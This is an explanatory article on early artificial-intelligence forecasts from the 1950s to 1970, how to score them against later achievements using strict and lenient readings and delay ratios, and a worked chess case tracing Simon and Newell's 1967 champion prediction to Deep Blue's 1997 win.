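# Early AI forecasts that came true decades late: chess, theorems, music, translation and general problem solving

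## The forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s and the argument they are used in

Between 1954 and 1970, several founders of artificial intelligence predicted when computers would reach certain milestones. They expected machines to translate between languages within about five years; to win the world chess championship, prove an important theorem and write music that critics admired within ten years; and to match human thought in general within a few decades. Some of these predictions came true about thirty years late, some about sixty, and some have not fully come true yet. People still quote them, usually as a warning, when they argue about how soon much more capable AI will arrive.

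The best-known forecasts date from 14 November 1957, when Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that served the US Air Force. Newell had recently moved from studying organisations to studying the mind. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions for the next ten years and added that "in a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems human minds had worked on.

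### What computers could do by 1957

In his talk, Simon listed what computers could already do. The blog Conversable Economist reprinted the list in 2020, in long extracts from the talk. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. A computer was designing small electric motors for a manufacturer, from the customer's specification to the finished design. Another played a decent game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. The Illiac, a computer at the University of Illinois, composed music in the counterpoint of Palestrina, and a judge whom Simon trusted found the results aesthetically interesting. Machine translation had been demonstrated publicly on a small scale in January 1954, when an IBM machine turned some carefully chosen Russian sentences into English.

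The most impressive item was Simon and Newell's own Logic Theorist, a program they had built with Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer, to look for proofs in elementary symbolic logic. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) describes how they gave it the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and then the first 52 theorems of the second chapter in order. The program could use the theorems it had already proved, and it proved 38 of the 52. About half the proofs took less than a minute and most of the rest took one to five, on a machine that did roughly 15,000 operations a second. The three men estimated that the problems were about as hard as high-school geometry. Mathematicians had known the answers for decades, but nobody had given the program the proofs.

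Simon did not say who wrote the checkers program, but it was almost certainly Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM who worked on it in his spare time. Two years after the talk, Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* showed that a computer could learn, in only eight or ten hours of playing time, to play better than the person who had programmed it. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position by adding up features such as the advantage in pieces. It assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. Samuel gave the program the rules, an indication of what counted as progress toward a win, and an incomplete list of features that might matter. The program then worked out how much weight to give each feature.

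### Heuristic search

Simon and Newell thought such programs worked because they used heuristic search, and this made them confident about the rest of their forecasts. Heuristic search uses rules of thumb to select the promising steps toward a goal and explores only those, whereas exhaustive search tries every possible step.

A safe with ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 99, has 100^10, or 10^20, possible combinations. A burglar who tries them one by one will on average get through half before the door opens. But if the lock is worn, so that each dial clicks faintly at its correct number, the burglar can follow a rule of thumb, "keep any number that clicks". The burglar can then settle one dial at a time, in about fifty tries each, and open the safe after about five hundred tries instead of 5 × 10^19.

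Logic and checkers offer weaker clues for narrowing a search. The Logic Theorist worked backward from the expression it had to prove, which ruled out many attempts before it made them. When it looked for a known theorem to adapt, it tried only the roughly one-tenth of its stock that resembled the target in features such as the number of distinct variables. Newell and colleagues estimated that their main exhaustive alternative would need hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the program proved in a few minutes. Samuel estimated that a complete exploration of checkers would involve about 10^40 choices of move and take 10^21 centuries at three choices per billionth of a second.

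A rule of thumb saves work but offers no guarantee, since it can discard the right path or follow a great many wrong ones. With all the earlier theorems in memory, the Logic Theorist needed about 45 minutes to prove Theorem 2.48, because it tried so many paths that led nowhere. It needed only about 15 minutes when it had just the axioms and one other theorem. Running time also rose steeply, perhaps exponentially, with each additional step in a proof. Newell and colleagues were building a theory of human thinking, and they took the slowdown from extra theorems as a sign that the program resembled a person in the grip of a habit. Both effects were also reasons to be less optimistic about how such programs would do on longer proofs.

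### Why it looked like the start of a fast climb

Simon and Newell moved quickly, going in three years from having no program to designing one that was not tied to any single subject. Simon's memoir of his colleague, *Allen Newell* (1997), dates Newell's "conversion experience" to September 1954, at a seminar on a program that recognised letters. By 15 December 1955 the Logic Theorist worked when simulated by hand, and by the summer of 1956 it ran on a computer. In the summer of 1957 Simon and Newell studied the record of one person solving logic problems and drew from it the idea for the General Problem Solver, a program that would compare its present situation with its goal, pick an operation known to reduce the difference, and repeat.

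The excitement also rested on an argument. Simon's talk separated well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, from ill-structured ones, where the goal is vague or nobody has a workable procedure. Until then, computers had dealt almost entirely with well-structured problems, while most of an executive's decisions are ill-structured. If heuristics now let computers handle ill-structured problems too, it was hard to say where progress would stop. Chess seemed to support the same conclusion. According to a history quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of early AI forecasts, the first researchers believed that the principles behind great chess would also be the principles behind intelligent behaviour generally.

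The programs did keep improving. At a panel discussion in 1961, Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, said that the IBM 704 was solving problems an order of magnitude harder than it had in 1958 or 1959. The computer model had not changed, so the gain came from better programming.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected to the predictions within months of the talk's publication, in the same journal. Simon and Newell's reply, *Letter to the Editor* (1958), summarised his complaint that they were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Progress in checkers was slower than those first ten hours suggested. In 1967, when the ten-year period forecast in the Pittsburgh talk ended, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (Samuel, 1967) described a greatly improved program that still could not outplay the masters.

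### The forecasters and their dates

Other researchers besides Simon and Newell made forecasts. Léon Dostert, a linguist at Georgetown University who had organised the 1954 translation demonstration with IBM, made the first of the famous dated forecasts. John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" and founded Stanford's AI project in 1963. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, was the first to argue in detail that a sufficiently good machine would design better ones and set off an "explosion". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described how to make a computer play chess before anyone had a machine that could run such a program. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), he wrote that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance but was of theoretical interest.

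Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Hubert Dreyfus were mainly sceptics. Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, became its best-known critic. Dreyfus, a philosopher, attacked the whole AI programme in a 1965 report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recounts that Dreyfus later adopted Bar-Hillel's phrase "first-step fallacy" for the belief that any early success lies on a continuous path to full AI.

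The table lists the main forecasts. A milestone is a stated achievement by a machine whose date someone can forecast and later check. The due date is the latest date the forecaster gave for the milestone, or the end of the range if the forecaster gave one.

| Forecaster | Date made | Milestone | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert | 1954 | Machine translation in important fields, for several languages | 1959 |
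| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Most theories in psychology take the form of programs, or of qualitative statements about programs | 1967 |
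| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Machines handle the whole range of problems that human minds have tackled | None ("visible future") |
| Good | 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1989 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 |
| Minsky | 1961 | Machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence | None ("within our lifetime") |
| Shannon | 1961 | Something not far from the robot of science fiction | 1976 |
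| Good | 1962 | Machines design better machines, and science advances explosively | 1978 |
| McCarthy | 1963 | A fully intelligent machine | 1973 |
| Good | 1965 | A machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity | 2000 |
| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating artificial intelligence is substantially solved | None exact ("within a generation") |
| Good | 1970 | The same machine as in his 1965 forecast | 2004 |
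| Minsky (disputed) | 1970 | A machine with the general intelligence of an average person | 1978 |

Some of these rows are much more reliable than others. The last comes from an article in *Life* magazine, and Minsky denied having said it. McCarthy's is a goal, not quite a forecast, and the table relies on the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 account of it. Good's 1959 figure was twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. It applied only if anyone managed it within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He was also the only one in the table to revise his date in print. Between 1962 and 1970 he pushed his central guess back sixteen years, from 1978 to 1994.

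Shannon is hard to classify because his own words support two readings. Mitchell quotes his forecast of a science-fiction robot as an echo of Simon's optimism. Muehlhauser cites other remarks, from 1961 and 1963, and counts him among the cautious because Shannon thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Sorting these men into believers and doubters based on one sentence each is probably a mistake.

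### The dispute

Some writers on AI progress list milestones that arrived years before most forecasters expected, such as the defeat of a Go champion in 2016 and gold-medal scores on Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. They conclude that AI tends to advance faster than people expect, and that today's forecasts, if anything, underestimate its speed.

Others answer that such a list begins conveniently late and omits decades of forecasts that erred in the opposite direction. Mitchell describes a field that has swung between confident prediction and disappointment since the 1950s, and she cites several of the forecasts in the table as examples. Conversable Economist argues more mildly that over-optimism in 1957 does not prove that optimism now is unfounded, but suggests that the people with the most expertise and imagination tend to understate the difficulties.

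Both sides rely on selected examples. The 1957 forecasts are famous partly because they failed, and a milestone makes the other list only if it came early. Mitchell's own examples have also dated. In mid-2021 she named conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than people expected, and within two years millions of people were talking to chatbots. A fairer test sets the questions in advance and scores all of them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports such a test. The median forecast was almost exactly right on a benchmark of very hard mathematics and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. But those forecasts were made only about a year ahead, so they are weak evidence of how well people forecast ten or twenty years ahead.

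The two sides may also be citing different kinds of forecasters. The 1957 forecasts came from people who built the programs, at the most exciting time in their field. The recent surprises are mostly measured against forecasts from surveys and panels. If builders predict advances decades too early and panels predict them too late, both sides' lists could be accurate without showing what to expect from the next forecast.

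The answer matters to anyone planning for advanced AI, because they need to know how long they have to prepare. Muehlhauser did his study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was deciding how to treat the risks from such systems. Suppose a credible expert says that machines able to do all intellectual work are ten years away. If achievements in this field usually take four times as long as forecasters allow, governments have forty years to write rules and researchers have as long to make the machines safe. If achievements usually come in half the time, they have five. Preparing too early wastes money and makes the next warning harder to believe, but preparing too late may be harder to undo, because the machines would arrive before the safeguards.

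To choose between these readings, a reader needs to know when a machine reached the milestone in each row of the table, under a stated interpretation of the forecaster's words, and how far that date was from the due date. The reader can then judge whether the old forecasts failed in one way or in several, whether they belong in the same sample as the recent surprises, and how much, if at all, their record should change a forecast made today.

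## How to score an old forecast

Scoring an old forecast means comparing the date the forecaster gave with the date a machine reached the milestone. The hard part is deciding exactly what the milestone was, because changing one or two words in its description can move the second date by years, or even to before the forecast was made.

### Find the first printed text

For the 1957 predictions the trail is short. William Rapaport, a computer scientist who was writing about the Turing test, emailed Simon to ask for the source of his prediction that a computer would beat the world chess champion within the decade. In the exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon pointed him to the 1958 article in *Operations Research* and advised him to read all of it. That was good advice, since Rapaport's version already differed from the printed one. The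 article contains four predictions, each for the next ten years:

1. A computer becomes "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A computer writes music that will be "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most psychological theories take the form of programs, "or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

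Several sources quote this text, and their wording agrees. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) and *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a 1997 mailing-list post, both quote all four predictions in full. *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein) gives the psychology prediction with the same ending.

It helps to check a quotation in more than one source, particularly when one of them is hostile. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused Dreyfus of clipping quotations to suit his case. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener on how well chess programs handled the early part of a game, but left out the next sentence, which said that when they go wrong they "commit absurdities". Dreyfus seems to have quoted the four predictions accurately. But he prints the "visible future" passage before them, while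 Conversable Economist prints it after them, so at least one rearranged the talk.

Sometimes no text by the forecaster exists. The disputed 1970 quotation in *Life*, for instance, reaches us only through a reporter.

### How retellings change a forecast

In an Encyclopedia.com entry, *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, Simon predicts that a computer will beat "a grand master". Most grandmasters are much weaker than the champion, so one would expect a machine to beat one sooner. The entry nevertheless uses the date for beating the champion, which makes Simon wrong by a factor of four about something he did not predict.

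Rapaport made a smaller slip when he wrote "beat" the champion where the article has "be" the champion. George Baylor, a former student of Simon's, made the same change in a remembrance that appears in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. A machine can beat the champion in a single, specially arranged match, but it has to enter and win the title contest to be the champion.

The same wiki page carries a memoir by Hans Berliner, who wrote chess programs at Carnegie Mellon. Berliner moves the prediction to 1956, which would make it due in 1966, and says Simon made it in his inaugural address as president of the Operations Research Society. But he remembers the condition about the rules. The wiki's one-line summary gets the year right but omits that condition. A retelling can get one detail right and another wrong, so each detail needs its own check.

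The most damaging cut is in Conversable Economist, which ends the psychology prediction at "qualitative statements". Many psychological theories in 1957 were already qualitative statements, so this version was more or less true when Simon made the prediction. The missing words make it a radical claim. Few psychologists then knew how to use a computer, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe how slowly they came to treat programs as theories, even at Simon's own university.

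Simon and his colleagues also blurred the wording. Dreyfus quotes a RAND paper of September 1958, ten months after the talk, in which Newell, Shaw and Simon recall having predicted "an important mathematical theorem" and music "regarded as aesthetically significant". This paraphrase drops the requirement that the theorem be new and the mention of critics. It is best to score the text of the talk rather than the paraphrase.

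### Note the date, the audience and the hedges

Simon spoke on 14 November 1957, so his ten years ran out on 14 November 1967. Dreyfus used that date, and hoped that AI researchers would meet then to compare their vision with reality. The 1997 post counts from the printing in early 1958. The difference of a couple of months hardly matters for a ten-year forecast, though being off by a year would be a serious error in scoring a two-year one.

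The audience is worth recording because people phrase things differently for different listeners. In a 1955 technical survey of how a machine might play chess, Newell wrote, according to Dreyfus, that the mechanisms he was proposing were so complicated that it was "impossible to predict whether they will work". Two years later he helped prepare a banquet speech predicting that a machine would be world chess champion within ten years. He may simply have become more confident, since the Logic Theorist came in between. Still, a list of forecasts from after-dinner speeches will probably make the field look more confident than a list from technical papers.

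Shortly before the predictions, Simon warned his listeners that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". Only the chess prediction has a condition, which affects how it should be scored. If a program had been good enough by 1967 but the chess authorities had refused to let it compete, the "unless" clause would have made the prediction void rather than wrong.

Comments that a forecaster makes decades later should not count. Simon told Rapaport that he regarded the predictions as highly successful, but *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) advises using only the words written at the time, because people edit their memories and come to believe that they were right. A clarification that the forecaster publishes before anyone knows the outcome is much better evidence. In 1958 Bellman complained, among other things,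 that Simon had talked of machines that "think", "learn" and "create" without defining the words. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to people. It seems fair to read "discover" in the theorem prediction the same way, as what a mathematician does.

### Decide whether anyone can score it

Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions about AI into four types:

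- *Timelines and outcomes* give a date for a milestone.
- *Scenarios* describe what will follow if some condition holds. One example is mass unemployment if somebody builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy.
- *Plans* are promises that a particular method will reach a goal if somebody carries it out.
- *Issues and metastatements* are claims about obstacles, or about the field as a whole.

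Only a timeline has a due date from which to measure a delay. A scenario stays untested until its condition holds, and a plan can succeed or fail only once somebody has tried it. Armstrong and colleagues class the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop as a plan, because its organisers expected ten men to make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. McCarthy's 1963 goal is probably a plan too. Dreyfus's claim that AI was close to the limit of what digital computers could do is a metastatement, which events have shown to be wrong but which had no due date.

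The four predictions in the talk are timelines, though the chess one also has a small element of scenario. The forecast for "a visible future" describes an outcome but gives no date, so neither a delay nor a delay ratio can be calculated for it.

Armstrong and colleagues also classify predictions by method: causal models, non-causal models such as trend lines, the outside view (grouping a case with others like it), philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. A forecast can be scored whatever its method, but the method affects what we can learn from a failure. Simon cited the speed of recent research but fitted no trend to it, so his predictions rest mainly on expert judgement. If they failed, that is evidence about how well experts judge their own field, but little evidence about forecasts from a model.

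A forecast with a timeline can still be too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives the example of a 1964 forecast of a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. This is hard to score because the internet reached thousands, millions and billions of people in different decades. The paper contrasts it with a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which is easy to mark right or wrong. Even precise wording may not be enough if nobody collected the figures. The psychology prediction has this problem because checking its claim about "most theories" would require a count of psychological theories, and I don't know of anyone who keeps one.

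### Write down a strict and a lenient reading

The strict reading is the most demanding interpretation the words allow, and the lenient reading is the least demanding. The table gives both readings for each of the four predictions.

| Prediction | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | A computer wins the official world title through the championship's own qualifying events | A computer beats the strongest human player in a match under tournament conditions |
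| Theorem | A computer finds and proves, without help, a new result that mathematicians consider important | A computer supplies an essential part of the proof of an important new result that people had stated |
| Music | Professional critics who know that a computer wrote the music credit it with considerable value | Some critics admire a computer's music, perhaps after a person has picked out the best pieces |
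| Psychology | More than half of current theories are programs, or explicit descriptions of how programs behave | The leading theories describe the mind as processing information the way a program does |

A reading of a forecast is too lenient if events had already met it when the forecast was made. The Illiac's music had already pleased one judge when Simon made his music prediction, so one friendly listener's approval cannot be enough to fulfil it.

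Armstrong and colleagues advise looking for the most reasonable version of a forecast that could turn out false, and only later asking whether it was true. This helps guard against exaggerating forecasts one dislikes and narrowing those one admires, a trick they trace to Schopenhauer's satirical guide to winning arguments. For forecasts by people without relevant expertise, they also suggest imagining that somebody quite different wrote the words, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, and seeing whether the judgement changes. This test seems useful for forecasts by Nobel laureates too.

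A scorer should decide what a forecast means before checking whether it came true. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, published a book in 1999 with many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and gave nine volunteers the list in random order. The volunteers had instructions to ask whether a prediction would have been useful to somebody planning ahead in 1999, which is a harder test than whether it looks impressive in hindsight. They made 531 assessments, rating 42% of them true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. A statement counted as true even if it came true two years late, in 2011. The reviews that Kurzweil himself commissioned credited him with 102 correct out of 108 (94%) on one count and 127 out of 147 (86%) on another. Some of the gap may come from how each side divided up the predictions, but a forecaster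 who can choose what a prediction meant after seeing the result also has many ways to count it as correct.

Anyone who reads the chess prediction now knows that Deep Blue, an IBM machine, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The best way to limit the effect of hindsight is to base both readings on the printed words and report a result for each. People on the mailing list didn't do this when they argued about the prediction that October. The original poster thought the match had arguably fulfilled it, although no title was at stake. Lee Daniel Crocker (1997) replied that he wanted to wait a few more years, because IBM had tuned the machine to beat one man and it would probably not have survived the qualifying rounds. They were applying different readings, and giving a date for each would have settled the argument.

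Open Philanthropy points out that one can still judge an imprecise forecast if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. In November 1967 no computer came close to the best human players, so the chess prediction had failed on any reading. The choice of reading matters only for measuring how late the prediction was.

### Date the fulfilment under each reading

The fulfilment date is when a machine reached the milestone under a stated reading. For chess, the lenient reading was fulfilled in May 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997, *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*). The strict reading must be dated separately and may not have been fulfilled.

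Accounts of achievements change in retelling, as accounts of forecasts do. Papert traced one example back to Dartmouth in 1956, where Minsky proposed some rules that a program might use to prove theorems in geometry. Before anyone had written the program, people tried the rules by hand on the theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The rules led to an elegant proof that needs no extra lines, because it shows that the triangle matches its own mirror image. As the story spread, "Minsky's rules suggested" became "a program generated a new proof" and then "a computer invented an elegant new proof". The cyberneticist Ross Ashby credited the proof to a geometry program by Herbert Gelernter, whose papers, according to Papert, never mention it. The proof was not new either, since Dreyfus found it attributed to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. Anyone who trusted the later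 version of the story might have marked the theorem prediction as fulfilled before 1960.

### Compute the delay and the delay ratio

With three dates in hand there are two things to calculate:

delay = fulfilment date − due date

delay ratio = (fulfilment date − forecast date) ÷ (due date − forecast date)

The delay is in years and is negative if the milestone came early. The ratio is the time the milestone took divided by the time the forecast allowed. A ratio of 1 means the milestone came on time, and a ratio below 1 means it came early.

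In an invented example, an engineer predicts in 1960 that a robot will pick strawberries as well as a farmhand by 1980. In 1995 a robot does this on raised beds in a greenhouse, which satisfies the lenient reading. The delay is 1995 − 1980 = 15 years, and the ratio of actual to predicted time is 35 ÷ 20 = 1.75. In 2020 a robot does it in any field where a farmhand could work, which satisfies the strict reading. By that reading, the delay is 40 years and the ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3. If the greenhouse robot had arrived in 1972, the lenient delay would have been −8 years and the ratio 0.6.

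The two measures, years late and the ratio of actual to forecast time, can rank forecasts differently. A 10-year forecast that comes true 30 years late has taken 40 years, a ratio of 4. A 50-year forecast that comes true 30 years late has taken 80 years, a ratio of 1.6. The delays are equal, but the 50-year forecaster had a much better idea of the size of the problem. A one-year forecast that takes four years also has a ratio of 4, but it is only three years late.

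The choice between ratio and delay matters most when using an old error to correct a new forecast. Suppose past forecasts in a field allowed 10 years for milestones that took 40, and an expert now says the next one is two years away. Multiplying by the old ratio gives eight years, and adding the old delay gives 32. The right correction depends on whether forecasters underestimate the time needed by a constant factor or overlook a fixed obstacle that takes decades to clear regardless of the forecast.

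Averaging ratios also requires care, because late milestones can have any ratio above 1, while early ones fall between 0 and 1. If one milestone takes four times as long as forecast and another takes a quarter of the time, the ordinary average of 4 and 0.25 is about 2.1, which wrongly suggests that forecasters usually allowed too little time. The geometric mean, the square root of 4 × 0.25, is 1, so the two errors cancel out.

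### Treat unresolved forecasts as minimum delays

If no machine has reached the milestone, the delay so far is a lower limit. If no robot had met the strict strawberry test by 2026, the entry would be "at least 46 years", with a ratio of at least 66 ÷ 20 = 3.3. Both figures would grow each year until a robot passed the test.

Leaving out forecasts that have not yet come true makes forecasters look better than they were. For example, three forecasts made in 1960 might all be due in 1970. If machines reach the first milestone in 1975 and the second in 1990, but still have not reached the third in 2026, the average delay for the first two is 12.5 years. Including the third at its minimum delay of 56 years raises the average to at least 27 years. The median is safer here because it is 20 years however long the third milestone takes. This works as long as fewer than half the forecasts are still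 unfulfilled.

### What a single date hides

"Within ten years" could mean that Simon and Newell thought each milestone was nearly certain by 1967, or only somewhat more likely than not. The first would be a bigger mistake, even though the delay is the same. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast error, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gave a 95% chance of a computer chess champion by 1967 would score 0.90, and one who gave 55% would score 0.30. The talk gives no probabilities, so there is no way to tell which score better fits Simon and Newell's forecast.

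A single date also leaves out the forecaster's uncertainty. If a forecaster who said 1967 actually expected a machine champion sometime between 1962 and 1972, one in 1971 would have fallen within that range, but the table would list it as four years late. The talk also lacks a baseline for comparison. As Open Philanthropy notes, one can judge how hard a forecast was by comparing it with a simple method, such as a poll of educated people at the time, but such comparisons are rarely available for old forecasts.

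Good was an exception because he gave ranges. He expressed his uncertainty as a ratio in 1959 and as a number of years in 1970, when he wrote "c. 1994 ± 10" (quoted by Muehlhauser). Even he did not say how likely the true date was to fall inside either range.

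## Chess: a champion forecast for 1967 that came in 1997

The chess prediction is the easiest of the four to judge, because tournament players have ratings and programs that enter tournaments can earn them too. When the ten years ended in November 1967, the best program played about as well as an average tournament player. A machine first beat the world champion almost thirty years later, and it relied much more on searching large numbers of positions than Simon and Newell had expected.

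### How the early programs chose a move

In 1950 Shannon set out the basic procedure, in which a program looks ahead to a chosen depth and scores every final position. Samuel's checkers program later worked in much the same way. In Shannon's sample formula, a queen was worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each badly placed pawn cost half a point, and each available move added a tenth. The score was the difference between the two sides' totals.

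Like Samuel's program, it assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for it. Shannon drew a small example in which White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine final positions. The worst scores after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first move and expect +1. This procedure is called minimax because White maximises the minimum score that Black can force.

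Shannon called a strategy "type A" if it examines every line to the same depth. *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1988, a reprint of their 1958 paper) describes an early program of this type, which looked two moves ahead for each side and scored positions on material and mobility. A "type B" strategy would follow forceful lines, such as checks and captures, until the position was quiet, and would skip moves that looked pointless.

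He expected type A to be slow and weak. With about 30 legal moves per turn, looking three moves ahead for each side produces roughly a billion positions. Even at one position per microsecond, a very optimistic speed in 1950, a machine would need more than 16 minutes per move. It would also make silly mistakes, because a search that stops halfway through an exchange of queens counts a queen as won when the opponent is about to take one back.

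Studies of human players also seemed to favour type B. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud over a position, and in the experiment that Shannon reproduced, the master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. A program that needed to consider a billion therefore seemed to be using the wrong method.

Simon, Newell and Shaw built their own chess program in the late 1950s. It worked toward goals, adjusted its expectations as it searched, and chose a move that was good enough rather than looking for the best one. Gobet's obituary, *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, says that Simon wanted to understand human thought and had no great ambition to build a strong player. According to *Computer Chess*, in Dr. Dobb's, the program needed more than an hour per move on RAND's Johnniac computer. In a memoir on the Chessprogramming wiki, Berliner says he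 had read the papers about the program and laughed at the prediction, because he saw nothing in them that resembled even master-level play. He adds that the program never played a tournament game.

### A way to skip moves without risk

A type A program can skip some positions by using a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Shannon's estimate of 16 minutes assumed that it had to score them all. Suppose that, in his small example, the program has found that White's first move guarantees +1. If the first reply it examines to the second move scores −7, Black can hold White to −7 or less, so the program can drop that move without looking at the other two replies. If the first reply to White's third move scores −6, it can drop that move too. It then scores five positions instead of nine and is certain to choose the same move as it would after scoring all nine.

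The rules of thumb in a type B program come with no such guarantee. How much alpha-beta saves depends on the order the program tries the moves in, and in the worst case the program has to score all nine.

Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, estimated that in a real game each extra half-move of depth, or ply, multiplies the number of positions by 38 without pruning and by about 6 with it. Because 6 is roughly the square root of 38, pruning lets a program look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation. An eight-ply search examines 1.7 million positions with pruning instead of 4 trillion. At 750,000 positions a second, that takes about two seconds instead of 67 days. Pruning cuts Shannon's 16-minute search to less than a tenth of a second.

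Several people, including Newell and Simon, found alpha-beta pruning independently. But the Chessprogramming wiki quotes McCarthy's remark that Shannon, Turing and other early chess programmers missed it, although people prune this way when they play. The wiki's *Claude Shannon* gives this oversight and de Groot's experiments as reasons why they preferred type B programs. Type B remained more popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and better search routines made type A programs stronger.

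Hsu and colleagues describe the change as a contest between an "emulation camp", which wanted computers to play as people do, and an "engineering camp", which didn't mind whether they did. The engineers won once programmers noticed that each additional ply added about 200 rating points. Tony Marsland's history of computer chess, in a collection with a preface by Thompson (1990), gives two examples. Cray Blitz began as a selective program, but the time it saved by discarding moves was often not worth the risk, and its programmers dropped the idea when they got a faster computer. The play-off win by Thompson's machine Belle in the 1980 computer championship was perhaps the best evidence so far that searching deeper could more than make up for knowing less about chess, which many AI researchers had found hard to accept.

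But the winning programs did add some selection to type A search. They followed captures until a position was quiet, as Shannon had suggested. Hsu later added a rule that searched further along any line where the program found only one good reply, and in 1987 his machine ChipTest used it to beat the reigning computer champion. Selection helped when added to a very large search but failed as a substitute for one.

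### Forty years of ratings

A chess rating measures a player's results against other rated players. Under the standard formula, a player rated *d* points higher than an opponent expects to score 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a win. A player with a 200-point lead therefore expects to score about 76%. An average tournament player is rated around 1500, a master 2200 and a grandmaster at least 2500.

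| Year | Program | Rating | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | First programs | About 800 | Beginner |
| 1967 | Mac Hack | About 1500 | Average tournament player |
| 1979 | Chess 4.x | 2000 | Expert |
| 1983 | Belle | 2203 | US master |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2552 | Weaker grandmaster |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Over 2700 | World champion |

The first and last figures come from a chart in Moravec's *Robot* (1998), and Belle's comes from *Creative Computing* (1984). The others are from Hsu and colleagues, who date Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, to 1966 and describe how well it played without giving an exact rating. The early figures are rough because the first programs hardly played anyone.

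The 1957 forecast was ambitious. Going from a rating of about 800 to champion in ten years meant gaining about 200 points a year. At 200 points per ply, faster hardware alone would have been enough only if computers had become six times faster every year, or about 60 million times faster in a decade. Simon and Newell must have been expecting most of the gain to come from better rules of thumb. Programs gained about 700 points between 1956 and 1967, which was fast progress but only about a third of what the forecast required.

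### The match, the delay and Simon's defence

Deep Thought began as a graduate student project at Carnegie Mellon, which grew out of Simon's Carnegie Institute of Technology. Most of the team then moved to IBM and built Deep Blue. Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought in both games of a 1989 exhibition, and beat Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in New York, in a match that ended on 11 May 1997.

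In a joint commentary, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan attributed Deep Blue's 1997 win to brute calculation, at 200 million positions a second. Simon, who wrote the other half with the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata, disagreed. Deep Blue's speed had only doubled since the 1996 match. With four or five moves worth considering at each turn, that let it search only a fraction of a ply (one player's move) deeper, yet the grandmasters watching saw a clear change in how it played. Simon and Munakata therefore credited most of the improvement to chess knowledge, such as a larger stock of openings and the ability to value a bishop differently depending on the pawns around it.

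This is a good argument about the improvement between 1996 and 1997, but it doesn't explain how computers reached Kasparov's level, which required search. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), written by the machine's designers, lists several different kinds of reasons for the machine's success, including the special search chip, the many processors working in parallel, the search extensions and a complex scoring formula. According to Gobet, Simon was disappointed that the machine had won by brute force.

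On the lenient reading, the forecast was due on 14 November 1967 and came true on 11 May 1997:

delay = 1997.4 − 1967.9 = 29.5 years

delay ratio = (1997.4 − 1957.9) ÷ (1967.9 − 1957.9) = 39.5 ÷ 10 = 3.95

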